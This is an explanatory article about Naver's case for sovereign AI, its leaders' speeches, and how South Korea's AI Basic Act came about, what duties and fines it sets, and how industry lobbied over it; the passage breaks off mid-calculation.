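# Naver's case for sovereign AI and its position on South Korea's AI Basic Act

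## Naver, sovereign AI and the AI Basic Act

Naver is South Korea's largest internet portal company. It runs the country's most used search engine and has offered its own large language model, HyperCLOVA X, since 2023. Its leaders argue that countries should have their own AI models and not depend on a few US firms, a position usually called "sovereign AI". In South Korea, Naver is subject to the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Some English texts call it the AI Framework Act, including *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The Act supports firms that build AI in South Korea but also places duties on them, so Naver has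 had reason both to welcome it and to worry about it.

### The company and the people who speak for it

US companies do not dominate the internet in South Korea as they do in most other countries. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article on the Act, puts Naver's share of the search market in 2025 at 63 percent and Google's at 30 percent, measured by the traffic each sends to a sample of local websites. Kakao, the other big domestic platform, has a near-monopoly in mobile messaging.

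Naver has built businesses in advertising, online shopping and content around search. A subsidiary, Naver Cloud, rents out computing power and sells AI services to companies and public bodies. The group also sells workplace software (Naver Works) and machine translation (Papago). *Naver offers Papago, Naver Works to support UNGC network* (Jo, 2026) reports that the company offered both to the UN Global Compact network in September 2026.

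Naver's HyperCLOVA X is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many services can run on, and its strength is Korean. In March 2025, The Korea Times' *Naver founder Lee returns as company board chief* judged that it would struggle to compete directly with models from Google and Meta. Naver said then that it was talking to foreign model makers about working together. Chiang's (2026) *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* notes that Naver later fell short in the government's competition to select domestic foundation models and has since pushed into military AI.

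Two people speak for the group as a whole: founder Lee Hae-jin and chief executive Choi Soo-yeon. Lee gave up the board chair in March 2017 and left the board in 2018 to work on Naver's overseas business as global investment officer. He returned as chair on 26 March 2025. Shareholders reappointed Choi at a meeting the same day, and she was still chief executive in autumn 2026.

Naver Cloud executives also speak about sovereign AI, often to prospective customers. In June 2026, Yu Kyung-bum, an executive director, spoke about sovereign AI for defence at a company seminar in Daejeon (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*). His colleague Bae Sung-jun discussed definitions in more detail in a talk in Seoul in October 2026.

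### What sovereign AI means

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build and run under its own control, with models, data and computing suited to its language and institutions. People who use the term disagree mostly over how much of it has to be domestic.

*Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national autonomy in AI, sets a standard that hardly any country would meet, since it includes ownership of data centres and even chip fabrication. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) requires only that a state be able to govern its important AI systems under national law and keep enough freedom of action over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. Sovereignty in this sense ranges from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers.

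Naver Cloud uses a looser definition of sovereign AI. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reports in *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"* (roughly, "computing sovereignty is decision-making power, not ownership") that Bae described it as the ability to build, run and change the whole system through domestic decisions. Under this definition, foreign chips and models are acceptable as long as someone in South Korea decides where the data is stored, which security rules apply and who may change the service or its price.

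A country can control one layer of an AI system but not another. Confusion about this is most common with data. A law that keeps data on servers inside the country achieves localisation, but *Sovereign AI* would not call this data sovereignty if a foreign company controls the technology that stores and processes the data.

A country can train its own AI model or use a foreign "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. Bae thinks the spread of open-weight models has made home-grown ones less necessary, even though Bae's company trains its own. *Sovereign AI* points out that even with a domestic model, updates and links to outside services can reintroduce foreign dependence.

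Chips and data centres also tend to have different owners, and US companies design most of the advanced chips. Naver's own plans bring together a US chipmaker and a South Korean data centre, with much of the money to come from abroad. *Nvidia invests US$1B in Naver's sovereign AI push* (Fan, 2026) reports that Nvidia intends to buy about 4.5 percent of Naver for US$1 billion. It also reports that the two companies and the investment firm Brookfield have a plan worth up to US$10 billion to turn Naver's data centre in Sejong into the core of a South Korean "sovereign AI factory".

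Bae cares most about operation, the layer his employer sells. He argued that anyone with land, electricity and capital can build a data centre, but running a cloud takes experience in sharing machines among many customers, fending off attacks and recovering from failures, which a country cannot buy quickly. He named Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud, Samsung SDS and Kakao Cloud as domestic firms with that experience. He conceded that South Korea is not self-reliant. His slides put foreign providers' share of the country's market for rented computing infrastructure at 62.1 percent in 2021.

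*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that control at that layer is enough. It distinguishes legal sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction and rights of access) from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide on a change and carry it out. It argues that weakness in the lower layers limits control of the layers above, however sound those are. For example, a Korean operator may make every decision about its service and still be unable to expand it if the supply of processors stops. Bae would presumably reply that no country makes everything, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* accepts that partial sovereignty is the realistic outcome for most. This leaves a judgement about how likely foreign suppliers are to cut a customer off, which definitions of sovereignty cannot settle.

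Legal control is the easiest part of AI sovereignty to acquire, because a state can regulate every AI service offered on its territory, including American ones, without owning any of the technology. South Korea did so with the AI Basic Act.

### How the Act came about

South Korea's AI Basic Act took two parliaments to pass. The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT had one of its agencies draft a text. Lawmakers proposed eleven bills in the National Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. That bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park attributes its failure to one principle, "allow first, regulate later", which civic groups attacked and the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing.

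According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the vote, the next Assembly started over with nineteen bills: five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored by both sides. The science committee merged them in November 2024. Lawmakers dropped the disputed principle and renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI". The chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members to pass the bill and fix any gaps later by amendment.

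The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* gives the vote as 260 of 264. Park says the margin was so wide because the ministry put promotion and regulation into a single bill so that each camp got something it wanted. He is not neutral, since he had advised the ministry against an EU-style law and later helped draft proposals for changing this one, but the mix of parties behind the nineteen bills fits his account.

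The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The enforcement decree, which fills in what the Act leaves open, followed only the day before the Act took effect. The Assembly had already passed a first amendment, merging nine further bills, on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026.

### What the Act promises the industry

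Article 6 of the AI Basic Act requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years, and Article 7 has a presidential council oversee strategy (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Articles 13 to 25, on industry, provide support for research and development, technical standards, training data, adoption of AI by companies and public bodies, small firms and start-ups, recruitment of specialists, regional clusters and AI data centres. Naver, which trains models and runs data centres, has an interest in several of these.

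*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the policy analyst Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), reports that lawmakers like to say 80 to 90 percent of the Act is promotion. The balance is less lopsided by article count, since the industry chapter makes up 17 of 46 articles and much of the rest covers definitions, institutions and procedure. Still, only six articles, 31 to 36, set out the main duties of businesses. Not all state support is provided under the Act. Lee also mentions an 8.6 trillion won (US$5.7 billion) research plan for strategic technologies that the ministry announced separately in March 2026.

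The January 2026 amendment mainly enlarged the promotional half. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes it as largely a legal footing for initiatives the government had already announced, including a new name for the presidential council and a national AI research institute. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) goes through the detail:

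- Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods or services (Article 16).
- The state may pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them (Article 17-2).
- Ministries may draw on a public venture fund to back AI start-ups (Article 18).
- Universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission (Article 22-2).

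Part of the amendment took effect with the main law on 22 January 2026. The ministry scheduled the parts that needed a revised decree, including the purchasing rule, for 21 July. The amendment did not change the compute threshold for safety duties or the maximum fine.

### What the Act requires of businesses

The duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers of AI and firms that offer products or services built on it. Naver does both. People and companies that receive these products or services are "users", and most of the duties are owed to them. In Park's example, one firm develops a hiring tool, another resells it, and an employer uses it to screen an applicant. Under the ministry's guidelines, the first two are operators and the employer is a user whom they must protect. The applicant is an "affected person", and the impact assessment is the only protection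 the statute gives her.

**Notice and labelling (Article 31).** An operator must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI. A line in the terms of use or on the screen is enough. The operator must also mark generated output as AI-generated. While the output stays inside the service, the ministry allows loose marking, such as a logo in the interface. Once a user can download or share it, the output needs either a mark people can perceive or a machine-readable one accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, sound or video must carry a mark that people can clearly recognise. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) lists exceptions for cases where the use of AI is obvious and for AI that a company uses only internally. Of the Act's duties, this one affects Naver most directly, because it applies to any generative feature the company offers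 the public.

Article 32 requires operators of the most powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to accidents, and report the results to the ministry. The decree sets the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) used in training, although Lee's account gives the figure per second. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Park wrote in 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. If so, Article 32 did not apply to HyperCLOVA X when the law took effect.

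**High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35).** The Act lists the areas in which AI can count as high-impact:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions such as hiring and lending
- transport
- public services
- the assessment of school pupils

Search and shopping are not on the list, though the government may add areas by decree. An operator must check whether its product qualifies and may ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, the operator needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, protection for users, human oversight, and records kept for five years. It must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's basic rights beforehand, but there is no penalty for failing to. In its guideline, the ministry interprets the whole category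 narrowly. In hiring, for instance, only fully automated systems count. Officials have said that little besides highly autonomous cars currently meets the definition. A cloud company that sells AI to banks, hospitals and government offices will have to watch that interpretation more closely than a search company would.

Article 36 concerns Naver's foreign competitors. Under it, a company with no address in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds, such as averaging a million daily users in South Korea.

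**Investigations and fines (Articles 40 and 43).** The science ministry may investigate operators, demand records, inspect premises, and order an operator to correct or suspend what it is doing. It can fine operators that fail to give advance notice, foreign firms that fail to appoint a representative, and anyone who disobeys its orders, up to a maximum of 30 million won (about US$20,000). If labels are missing, or high-impact AI lacks safeguards, the ministry first issues a corrective order. The top fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, and Lee doubts that the Korean maximum would mean much even to a medium-sized company. The ministry is holding back from nearly all investigations and fines for at least the first year.

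## What Lee Hae-jin and Choi Soo-yeon argue

Naver's two leaders defend sovereign AI mainly as a way to preserve diverse viewpoints. They say that if a few models answer everyone's questions, people everywhere will end up with the same few viewpoints. Lee told heads of state this in 2024 and was still saying it in July 2026. Choi agrees but focuses more on services and data centres. Both say less about the risk that a foreign supplier or its government could cut off a country's access, although that is the argument recent events support most.

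### The speeches

Lee, then Naver's global investment officer, made the argument most fully on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, in a session with heads of state, international organisations and AI companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* (2024), he contrasted search, where the user picks from many results, with AI, which answers immediately and offers no choice. He thought this would affect children and teenagers most. He quoted the slogan from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that those who control the present control the past, and warned that a handful of dominant AIs could shape how people see history and culture. He wanted many models, each familiar with its own region, and offered Naver's help to countries that wanted one.

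Choi made much the same case on 19 July 2024 at a business forum in Jeju. According to NAVER's summary, *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion*, she said that Naver's search engine puts the closest answer at the top but still shows other documents, whereas AI users will mostly see a single answer. Recalling a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, she also said that a model may speak many languages naturally and still be "foreigner-like", and that there is room for models that understand local culture and context.

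On 26 March 2025, the day he returned as chair, Lee told reporters after the shareholders' meeting that it was "very sad" that the world used only one or two search engines and AIs. Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin* also reports that he said Naver had survived 25 years against companies like Google, and that he was open to working with big technology firms, including Nvidia.

Choi's best-known speech since then was a ten-minute keynote on 29 October 2025 at the APEC CEO Summit in Gyeongju, a meeting of business leaders from Asia-Pacific economies. The head of Amazon Web Services and a Meta vice president spoke in the same session. Choi called diversity one of Naver's key values and said that each nation's culture should have a place in the AI ecosystem, according to excerpts in NAVER (2025). But her main subject was data centres. The company's press release, *AI is a tool that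 delicately interconnects the digital ecosystem* (2025), quotes her calling them "core infrastructure" and asking for larger tax incentives, simpler procedures and looser rules on where companies may build them.

Choi took this argument further on 27 April 2026 at SusHi Tech, a technology conference in Tokyo, where Naver's session was about AI as "social infrastructure". *Shaping the Infrastructure of Future Cities* (2026), by Naver's robotics and mapping subsidiary NAVER LABS, quotes her saying that Naver's AI "is not just about building larger and more advanced models". The aims she named were useful services, growth for small businesses, and each country's ability to keep its digital sovereignty. One example was CareCall, which runs on HyperCLOVA X and checks on elderly people in the Japanese city of Izumo.

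Lee argued for diversity again on 24 July 2026 at an AI summit in San Francisco, which South Korea's president attended. Jeong (2026), in *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자"* (roughly, "Nvidia and Brookfield invest 14.6 trillion won in Naver"), reports that Lee did not want one or two groups to dominate and manipulate the internet and AI. Lee said countries, groups and individuals should each have several AIs.

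Lee's and Choi's arguments are compatible, but Lee talks mostly about who shapes people's beliefs, while Choi talks mostly about what AI does for cities, shops and pensioners. Some of the difference probably comes from their jobs, since Choi, as chief executive, has services to sell. Her "social infrastructure" argument is a weaker case for sovereignty, because a foreign company can check on pensioners too. She needs Lee's points about culture and control to explain why the provider should be local.

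### One answer instead of many

The diversity argument has four steps:

1. People will ask an AI what they now ask a search engine, and will usually see one answer.
2. Many of those questions, particularly about history and culture, have no single right answer.
3. A model's answer carries the outlook of the material it learned from.
4. If a few companies supply everyone's models, a few outlooks will crowd out the rest.

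Naver has helped bring about the first step. At the March 2025 meeting where Lee called the world's reliance on one or two AIs sad, Choi said Naver would add AI Briefing to its search service the next day. KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025) describes the feature as offering summaries and recommendations.

The problem with the remedy is that a Korean user who asks a Korean model still gets one answer, only from a different company. Given its lead in search, Naver would be well placed to become the dominant source that Lee warns about. Orwell's slogan is also awkward for him, because in the novel it belongs to a ruling party that rewrites its own country's records.

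More national models would still add variety to the world as a whole, and that may be all Lee meant in 2024. For example, Asia Business Daily's *Only Sovereign AI Survives* (2024) complains that AI from the big US companies uses the name Sea of Japan for what Koreans call the East Sea. A Korean model and a Japanese one would presumably use different names, so the world would have both. But a person using just one of them would learn about the dispute only if its developer had trained it to mention such disputes. An American developer could do that too, and so could any company that copied the layout Choi praised in Jeju, which puts one answer on top and other documents underneath.

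Lee's newer wording partly addresses this objection. He now speaks of several AIs for every country, group and individual, which is more than one national champion could supply. That would require competition inside South Korea, including from foreign models.

### Does a Korean model know Korea better?

Choi's remark about "foreigner-like" AI is easier to test. Naver has published its own results, mostly against models of similar size. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (January 2026) reports that the company's small multimedia model beat every model it was compared with, by a large margin, on three Korean tests: KMMLU-Pro (professional knowledge), HAERAE (Korean culture and general knowledge) and KoBALT (command of the language). It also won every English test in the report, which makes the Korean result hard to interpret because the other models may have been weaker overall.

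*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), also from January, is Naver Cloud's report on a larger model that can reason at length before answering. It compares Naver's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model processes, with an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022. For general Korean text, Naver's fits an average of 2.15 characters into each unit and OpenAI's fits 1.56. Naver's model therefore needs about 27 percent fewer units for the same text, so processing Korean takes less computation. For general English text, Naver's tokenizer does slightly worse, at 4.55 characters against 4.82. These figures measure efficiency rather than understanding, and the OpenAI tokenizer used in the comparison is old.

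In June 2026, *KCSAT-ML* tested Korean and foreign models on questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The 32-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X model scored 87.2 when it reasoned at length and 39.5 when it did not. Its knowledge of Korea was the same both times, so doing well on this exam depends heavily on reasoning. Among the smallest models, Naver's three-billion-parameter version scored 4.4 and a two-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 1.2. Both scores are too low for the difference to mean much.

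Upstage, another South Korean developer, has published a comparison with more recent foreign models, but for its own Solar Open 2 rather than HyperCLOVA X. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026), Solar averages 85.4 on a set of Korean tests, half a point above the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 84.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini averages 80.8 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 69.6, though both are fast, cheap models and not their makers' best.

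Upstage also ran a blind comparison of Solar's and DeepSeek's answers in 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar's biggest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage says this is because the right answer in these areas depends on Korean norms, for example on which perspective to take on a contested Korean issue. It adds that a model can be fluent and still default to a "foreign frame". This is the best evidence for Choi's point, though it comes from a company assessing its own product.

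This doesn't mean a Korean company has to build the model from scratch. When Naver's engineers tried a filter designed for English educational text on their Korean documents, which include many game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides, it often threw out useful ones. They fixed the problem by training a new filter on Korean examples, starting from a small Qwen model. Local knowledge clearly mattered, but they could add it to a foreign model. An American company could presumably do the same with a whole language model if it had enough Korean data and staff, though Naver has the advantage of already having both.

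### Depending on foreign suppliers

If the best AI comes from abroad, the supplier or its government can withdraw it, raise the price or change the terms. A country with a usable alternative is less vulnerable to this and can negotiate better terms. Lee comes close to this argument when he objects to control by one or two groups, as does Choi when she speaks of digital sovereignty. Ha Jung-woo, a former head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, has made it more plainly, but on behalf of the government. On 31 August 2026, as the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, he said that export controls on top models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*) and that unequal access to leading models could open gaps between countries' capabilities.

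He had in mind the US government's order of 12 June 2026 that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two top models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). DigitalToday reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but that the company's other models stayed available. Shin So-youn's *US export controls on Mythos* (2026) reported that South Korean government agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing, an AI security coalition built around Mythos, when their membership came into doubt.

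A cut-off no longer seems far-fetched, but it is less clear that a domestic model would have helped. The agencies lost access to one of the strongest models in the world, and a replacement would have had to be nearly as good at the same work. HyperCLOVA X lagged behind the big foreign models in 2025, though other Korean models have since come close on particular tests. Four days after the order, Upstage said its new model scored 98 percent on Tau2Bench, which tests how well AI agents use tools, compared with 98.5 percent for Fable 5 (DigitalToday, 2026). That result does not show that the model could replace Mythos in security work.

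Foreign open-weight models offer another form of insurance. Once a Korean company has downloaded one, no foreign government can switch it off, though the developer may stop publishing new versions, leaving the company with a model that slowly goes out of date. President Lee Jae-myung overlooked this in June 2025 when he compared opponents of sovereign AI to people who see no need to farm in South Korea because Vietnam has plenty of rice (Financial News, 2025, *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?*). The comparison works better for models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers, because people have to keep buying rice, while a company can keep using a model it has downloaded.

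Naver also makes a security argument when it sells to the armed forces. In *Naver's Lee Hae-jin bets big on AI with defense push, Nvidia meeting*, Park Hye-rim (2026) quotes a Naver Cloud official who says that owning data centres and cloud infrastructure gives the company an edge in data sovereignty. That is a good reason to keep military data on Korean machines under Korean operators, but it does not determine which model should run on them.

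### Building models for other countries

Lee's offer in Seoul to help other countries is also a business plan. In Jeju, Choi said that Naver wanted to use its experience with models centred on a native language to support "various countries around the world", according to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, "Collaborating with Various Companies"* (2024). Naver would supply methods, software and sometimes infrastructure, and a local partner would supply data and knowledge of the country.

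Naver has signed three agreements along these lines:

- **Saudi Arabia, March 2024.** A memorandum with Aramco Digital, part of the state oil company's group, to develop sovereign AI based on an Arabic language model.
- **Philippines, May 2024.** An agreement with the internet provider Converge ICT on cloud services and AI under national control.
- **Thailand, May 2025.** A memorandum with Siam AI Cloud to build a Thai language model by the end of 2025, followed by an AI agent for tourism.

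There is no sign yet that any of them has led to a working model. *Only Sovereign AI Survives* (2024) mentions only signed agreements for Saudi Arabia and the Philippines, and says that visible results are unlikely soon. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud to Build Thai Language-Based LLM with Local Partner* (2025) gives the Thai timetable but was written before the work began. In April 2026, after the Thai deadline had passed, Naver's session in Tokyo featured CareCall, workplace software and digital copies of cities, including projects in Saudi Arabia. Accounts of the session from NAVER LABS and in Asia Business Daily's *Suyeon Choi* (2026) mention no Thai or Arabic model.

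The export plan is also hard to reconcile with the argument about culture. If a Korean company can learn to build a good Thai model with Thai data and a Thai partner, Google or OpenAI can use the same method to build a good Korean one. Naver can answer that its customers get control as well as a model. Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yu-won, said the aim in Thailand was to give the country the ability to develop and run AI itself. Thailand would gain something from this that it would not get by renting a US service, but if the Thai partner still depends on Naver for updates, the country will mostly have switched from a US supplier to a Korean one.

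### The commercial interest

An obvious objection is that these arguments are a sales pitch. Choi has come close to saying so. She said in Jeju that sovereign AI was the answer to how Naver should compete with the global technology giants and what business it should be in. *Only Sovereign AI Survives* calls it a niche strategy that could bring in revenue abroad and perhaps government support at home. The timing of Lee's recent statements fits this reading. When Naver announced its data centre alliance with Nvidia on 8 June 2026, he said that it gave regions and countries a concrete way to build sovereign AI (ZDNet Korea, 2026, *네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'*). ZDNet Korea reported that later that day, with Huang beside him, he called Naver the only company able to meet the surging demand. His San Francisco speech on diversity accompanied the announcement of the Nvidia and Brookfield investment.

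The reply is that an interested party can still be right. Washington's June order cut off South Korean users, regardless of whether Naver gains from warning about such cutoffs. Similarly, the foreign frame in a model's answers is real even though Upstage sells an alternative. US companies also have a commercial interest in telling governments that they don't need their own models.

Naver's own interest matters more when its leaders propose a solution than when they describe the problem. Their arguments support having several models, good coverage of a country's own language and a fallback if a supplier disappears. A country could get these more cheaply by adapting an open-weight model or paying several small developers, but Naver has little reason to recommend either. Choi's argument about culture in Gyeongju does not by itself explain why data centres should get tax breaks.

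## What Naver and its trade association have said about the law

Naver has said little in its own name about the AI Basic Act. Before parliament passed it, Ha Jung-woo, then a senior Naver executive, advised legislators to first pass narrower laws promoting AI. After it passed, Choi Soo-yeon asked them to support the industry, apparently without requesting a change to any particular clause. The detailed objections came from the Korea Internet Corporations Association, or K-Internet, a trade body to which Google and Meta also belong. The government has since partly addressed those objections, and the remaining requirements are a light burden for a company of Naver's size.

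### What Naver said itself

On 31 July 2024, Ha, then head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, told a National Assembly seminar on the planned law that AI had become a contest between nations. He said South Korea needed a good basic law, but that writing one would take a long time. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, he proposed that parliament meanwhile pass two separate, narrower laws, one to promote the AI industry and one to spread AI literacy.

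Four weeks later, according to MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), he advised the government and parliament to concentrate on laws of this kind rather than spend time and energy on an all-encompassing act. In July he had wanted the narrow laws as well as the basic law, but now he seemed to want them instead of it. The difference may come from MLex's wording, since its short summary only paraphrases him. Parliament took neither approach, and in December it passed a single act that combined promotion with regulation.

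Choi made her appeal on 19 February 2025, when ten members of the National Assembly's science committee visited Naver's headquarters. She had just attended the AI Action Summit in Paris and said that competition to protect domestic companies was fierce. She mentioned US Vice President J.D. Vance's complaint that rules like the EU's AI Act burden American companies, and China's support for its own firms. Asia Business Daily quotes her as saying "We strongly request attention to promote the AI industry", but quotes nothing from her about South Korea's Act, which the government had promulgated a month earlier. She may have mentioned Vance to hint that she wanted lighter rules, but she explicitly asked only for support.

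When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, Kakao explained to the press how it was labelling AI-generated videos, but no Naver statement from that day seems to be available. Asia Business Daily's *We Complied* also describes the visible marks that Samsung and SK Telecom put on AI images. It mentions Naver only as a member of C2PA, a consortium that sets a technical standard for recording where a file came from.

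Naver's fullest comment on the law in force is in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), a set of voluntary rules published that July. Naver lists the Act among the changes that led it to revise the rules and explains how it is adapting to the law, but does not ask the government to change anything.

No submission in Naver's own name on the bill or the enforcement decree appears to be public either. Naver may have given officials its views privately, but no public record shows what it said. Two international technology lobbies did file comments under their own names. CCIA (2025) told the science ministry that it had serious concerns about the draft decree, including its provisions on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. In August 2026, the software industry lobby BSA asked the ministry, in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026) (roughly, "draft notice on how to carry out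 AI safety duties"), to hold back the notice until it had finished revising the Act.

### What K-Internet asked for and what it got

K-Internet's members include Naver, Kakao and Coupang, but also Google Korea, Netflix and Meta. Its positions are therefore ones that both Naver and its US competitors can support, which makes it an unlikely advocate of sovereign AI.

On 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, the association's research institute published a paper whose title called the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute complained of vague definitions, costly procedures and too little technical and financial support. It also argued that South Korea was following the EU while the United States and Japan gave companies more freedom.

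K-Internet's chairman, Park Sung-ho, took these complaints to the science committee on 25 February 2025, six days after its members had visited Naver. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that he used Naver as an example when discussing a different set of rules, the Fair Trade Commission's plans for regulating platforms. He feared that these might stop Naver's AI from answering with material from Naver's own blogs and maps, because the commission could treat this as Naver favouring its own services. He did not claim to speak for Naver.

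Park's main request was for the promotional parts of the Act to start first and the regulatory parts to follow in phases, with a grace period of two to three years. By April he was calling for a three-year postponement, although Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* also quotes his doubts about whether postponement alone was the best solution. The Act took effect on schedule, and the ministry granted a grace period of at least one year, which could end as early as January 2027. That is shorter than Park wanted, and the duties he wanted delayed already apply during it.

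He got more of what he wanted on investigations, at least for now. K-Internet had objected that a simple complaint was enough to bring inspectors to a company's offices. In April 2025 the ministry told start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions, and they replied that without clear criteria officials could decide as they liked. One start-up representative said that a malicious complaint could destroy a company with no legal team, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. During the grace period the ministry plans to investigate only in exceptional circumstances, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations, according to a note by Korean lawyers published by Chambers. When the period ends, companies will depend more on the ministry choosing not to investigate.

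Park worried about labelling rules that would require a ten-second disclaimer in a short voice clip or a large notice across a beautiful video. Before publishing its final guidelines, the ministry revised the ones on transparency the most. Under the final version, the labelling duty does not apply to people who merely use AI tools, and output that stays inside a service can carry lighter marking.

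A July 2026 bill from Kim Woo-young, a Democratic Party lawmaker, would go further by exempting AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. Critics of the current rule were worried about uses such as background generation and colour correction, according to ZDNet Korea. Films, games and other cultural products would still need a notice, but only the least intrusive one that is effective.

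High-impact AI remains the least settled of these issues. K-Internet had said that developers could not tell early in a project whether the category would apply to them. The ministry then issued guidelines, but at a seminar on 16 November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that companies trying to obey the law still could not always tell. The Act applies to firms that "provide" AI. Kang pointed out that a bank with its own loan-screening system could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it need not tell applicants about the AI. Naver Cloud could not use that argument for a model it sells to a bank.

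ZDNet Korea's account of the seminar lists other open questions, such as whether the lending category extends to insurance pricing or automated investing, and whether the hiring category covers other personnel decisions. Classification can also be unclear when a person makes the final decision. If an employee approves a loan after seeing an AI score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the result. Kang wanted clear boundaries but did not propose putting all these uses in the high-impact category.

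### The complaint that the Act protects people too little

Kang's loan example also supports the opposite criticism, because an applicant who doesn't know AI assessed her cannot challenge the assessment. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said the Act does not deal adequately with compensation or how developers and operators should share responsibility. He thought these gaps would matter more as AI agents act on people's behalf, but he also wanted the government to study the costs and benefits before adding rules.

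Civil society groups think the Act's thresholds are ineffective and its penalties too weak. Seungmin Helen Lee reports that the human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create loopholes, and that human rights lawyers said the Act does not protect people from AI-enabled impersonation or fraud. She cites Grok, a model from the US company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a watermark on such images, with a possible fine if it was missing, but would not help the person pictured. A separate criminal law punishes making such images for distribution with up to five years in prison.

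The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min also seems to have been dismissive, judging by the title of an opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. It was published after the first draft of the decree came out in September 2025. A year later, twelve lawmakers proposed a supplementary law that would let people demand an explanation or review of AI decisions and use public AI services without discrimination. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill was meant to make up for the existing Act's focus on industry, technology and safety.

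K-Internet and these critics agree that the definition of high-impact AI is too vague, but they disagree about whether the law is too strict. The weak penalties and long grace period support the critics' position, at least for large companies. Small companies have a better case for calling the law too strict. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, which Lee cites, 98 percent of 101 South Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

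### What the duties cost Naver

Naver clearly falls under the Act. The law firm Shin & Kim names Naver and OpenAI as typical AI developers in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (roughly, "The AI Basic Act and the content industry", 2026). But the labelling duty probably changes Naver's services only modestly, because AI Briefing and the shopping agent show their answers on Naver's own pages, where looser marking rules apply. The stricter rules matter mainly for tools whose output people can download or share.

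Naver says it was the first South Korean company to join C2PA, in July 2024 (NAVER). Membership should help with machine-readable marks, but not with the visible or audible notice that must accompany them. Bloggers who post AI-generated pictures on Naver's platform count as users and have no duty to label them, so a lot of unmarked AI content could appear there without anyone breaking the law.

The safety duties in Article 32 are further away. They start at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and a common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate how large a model that implies:

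training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

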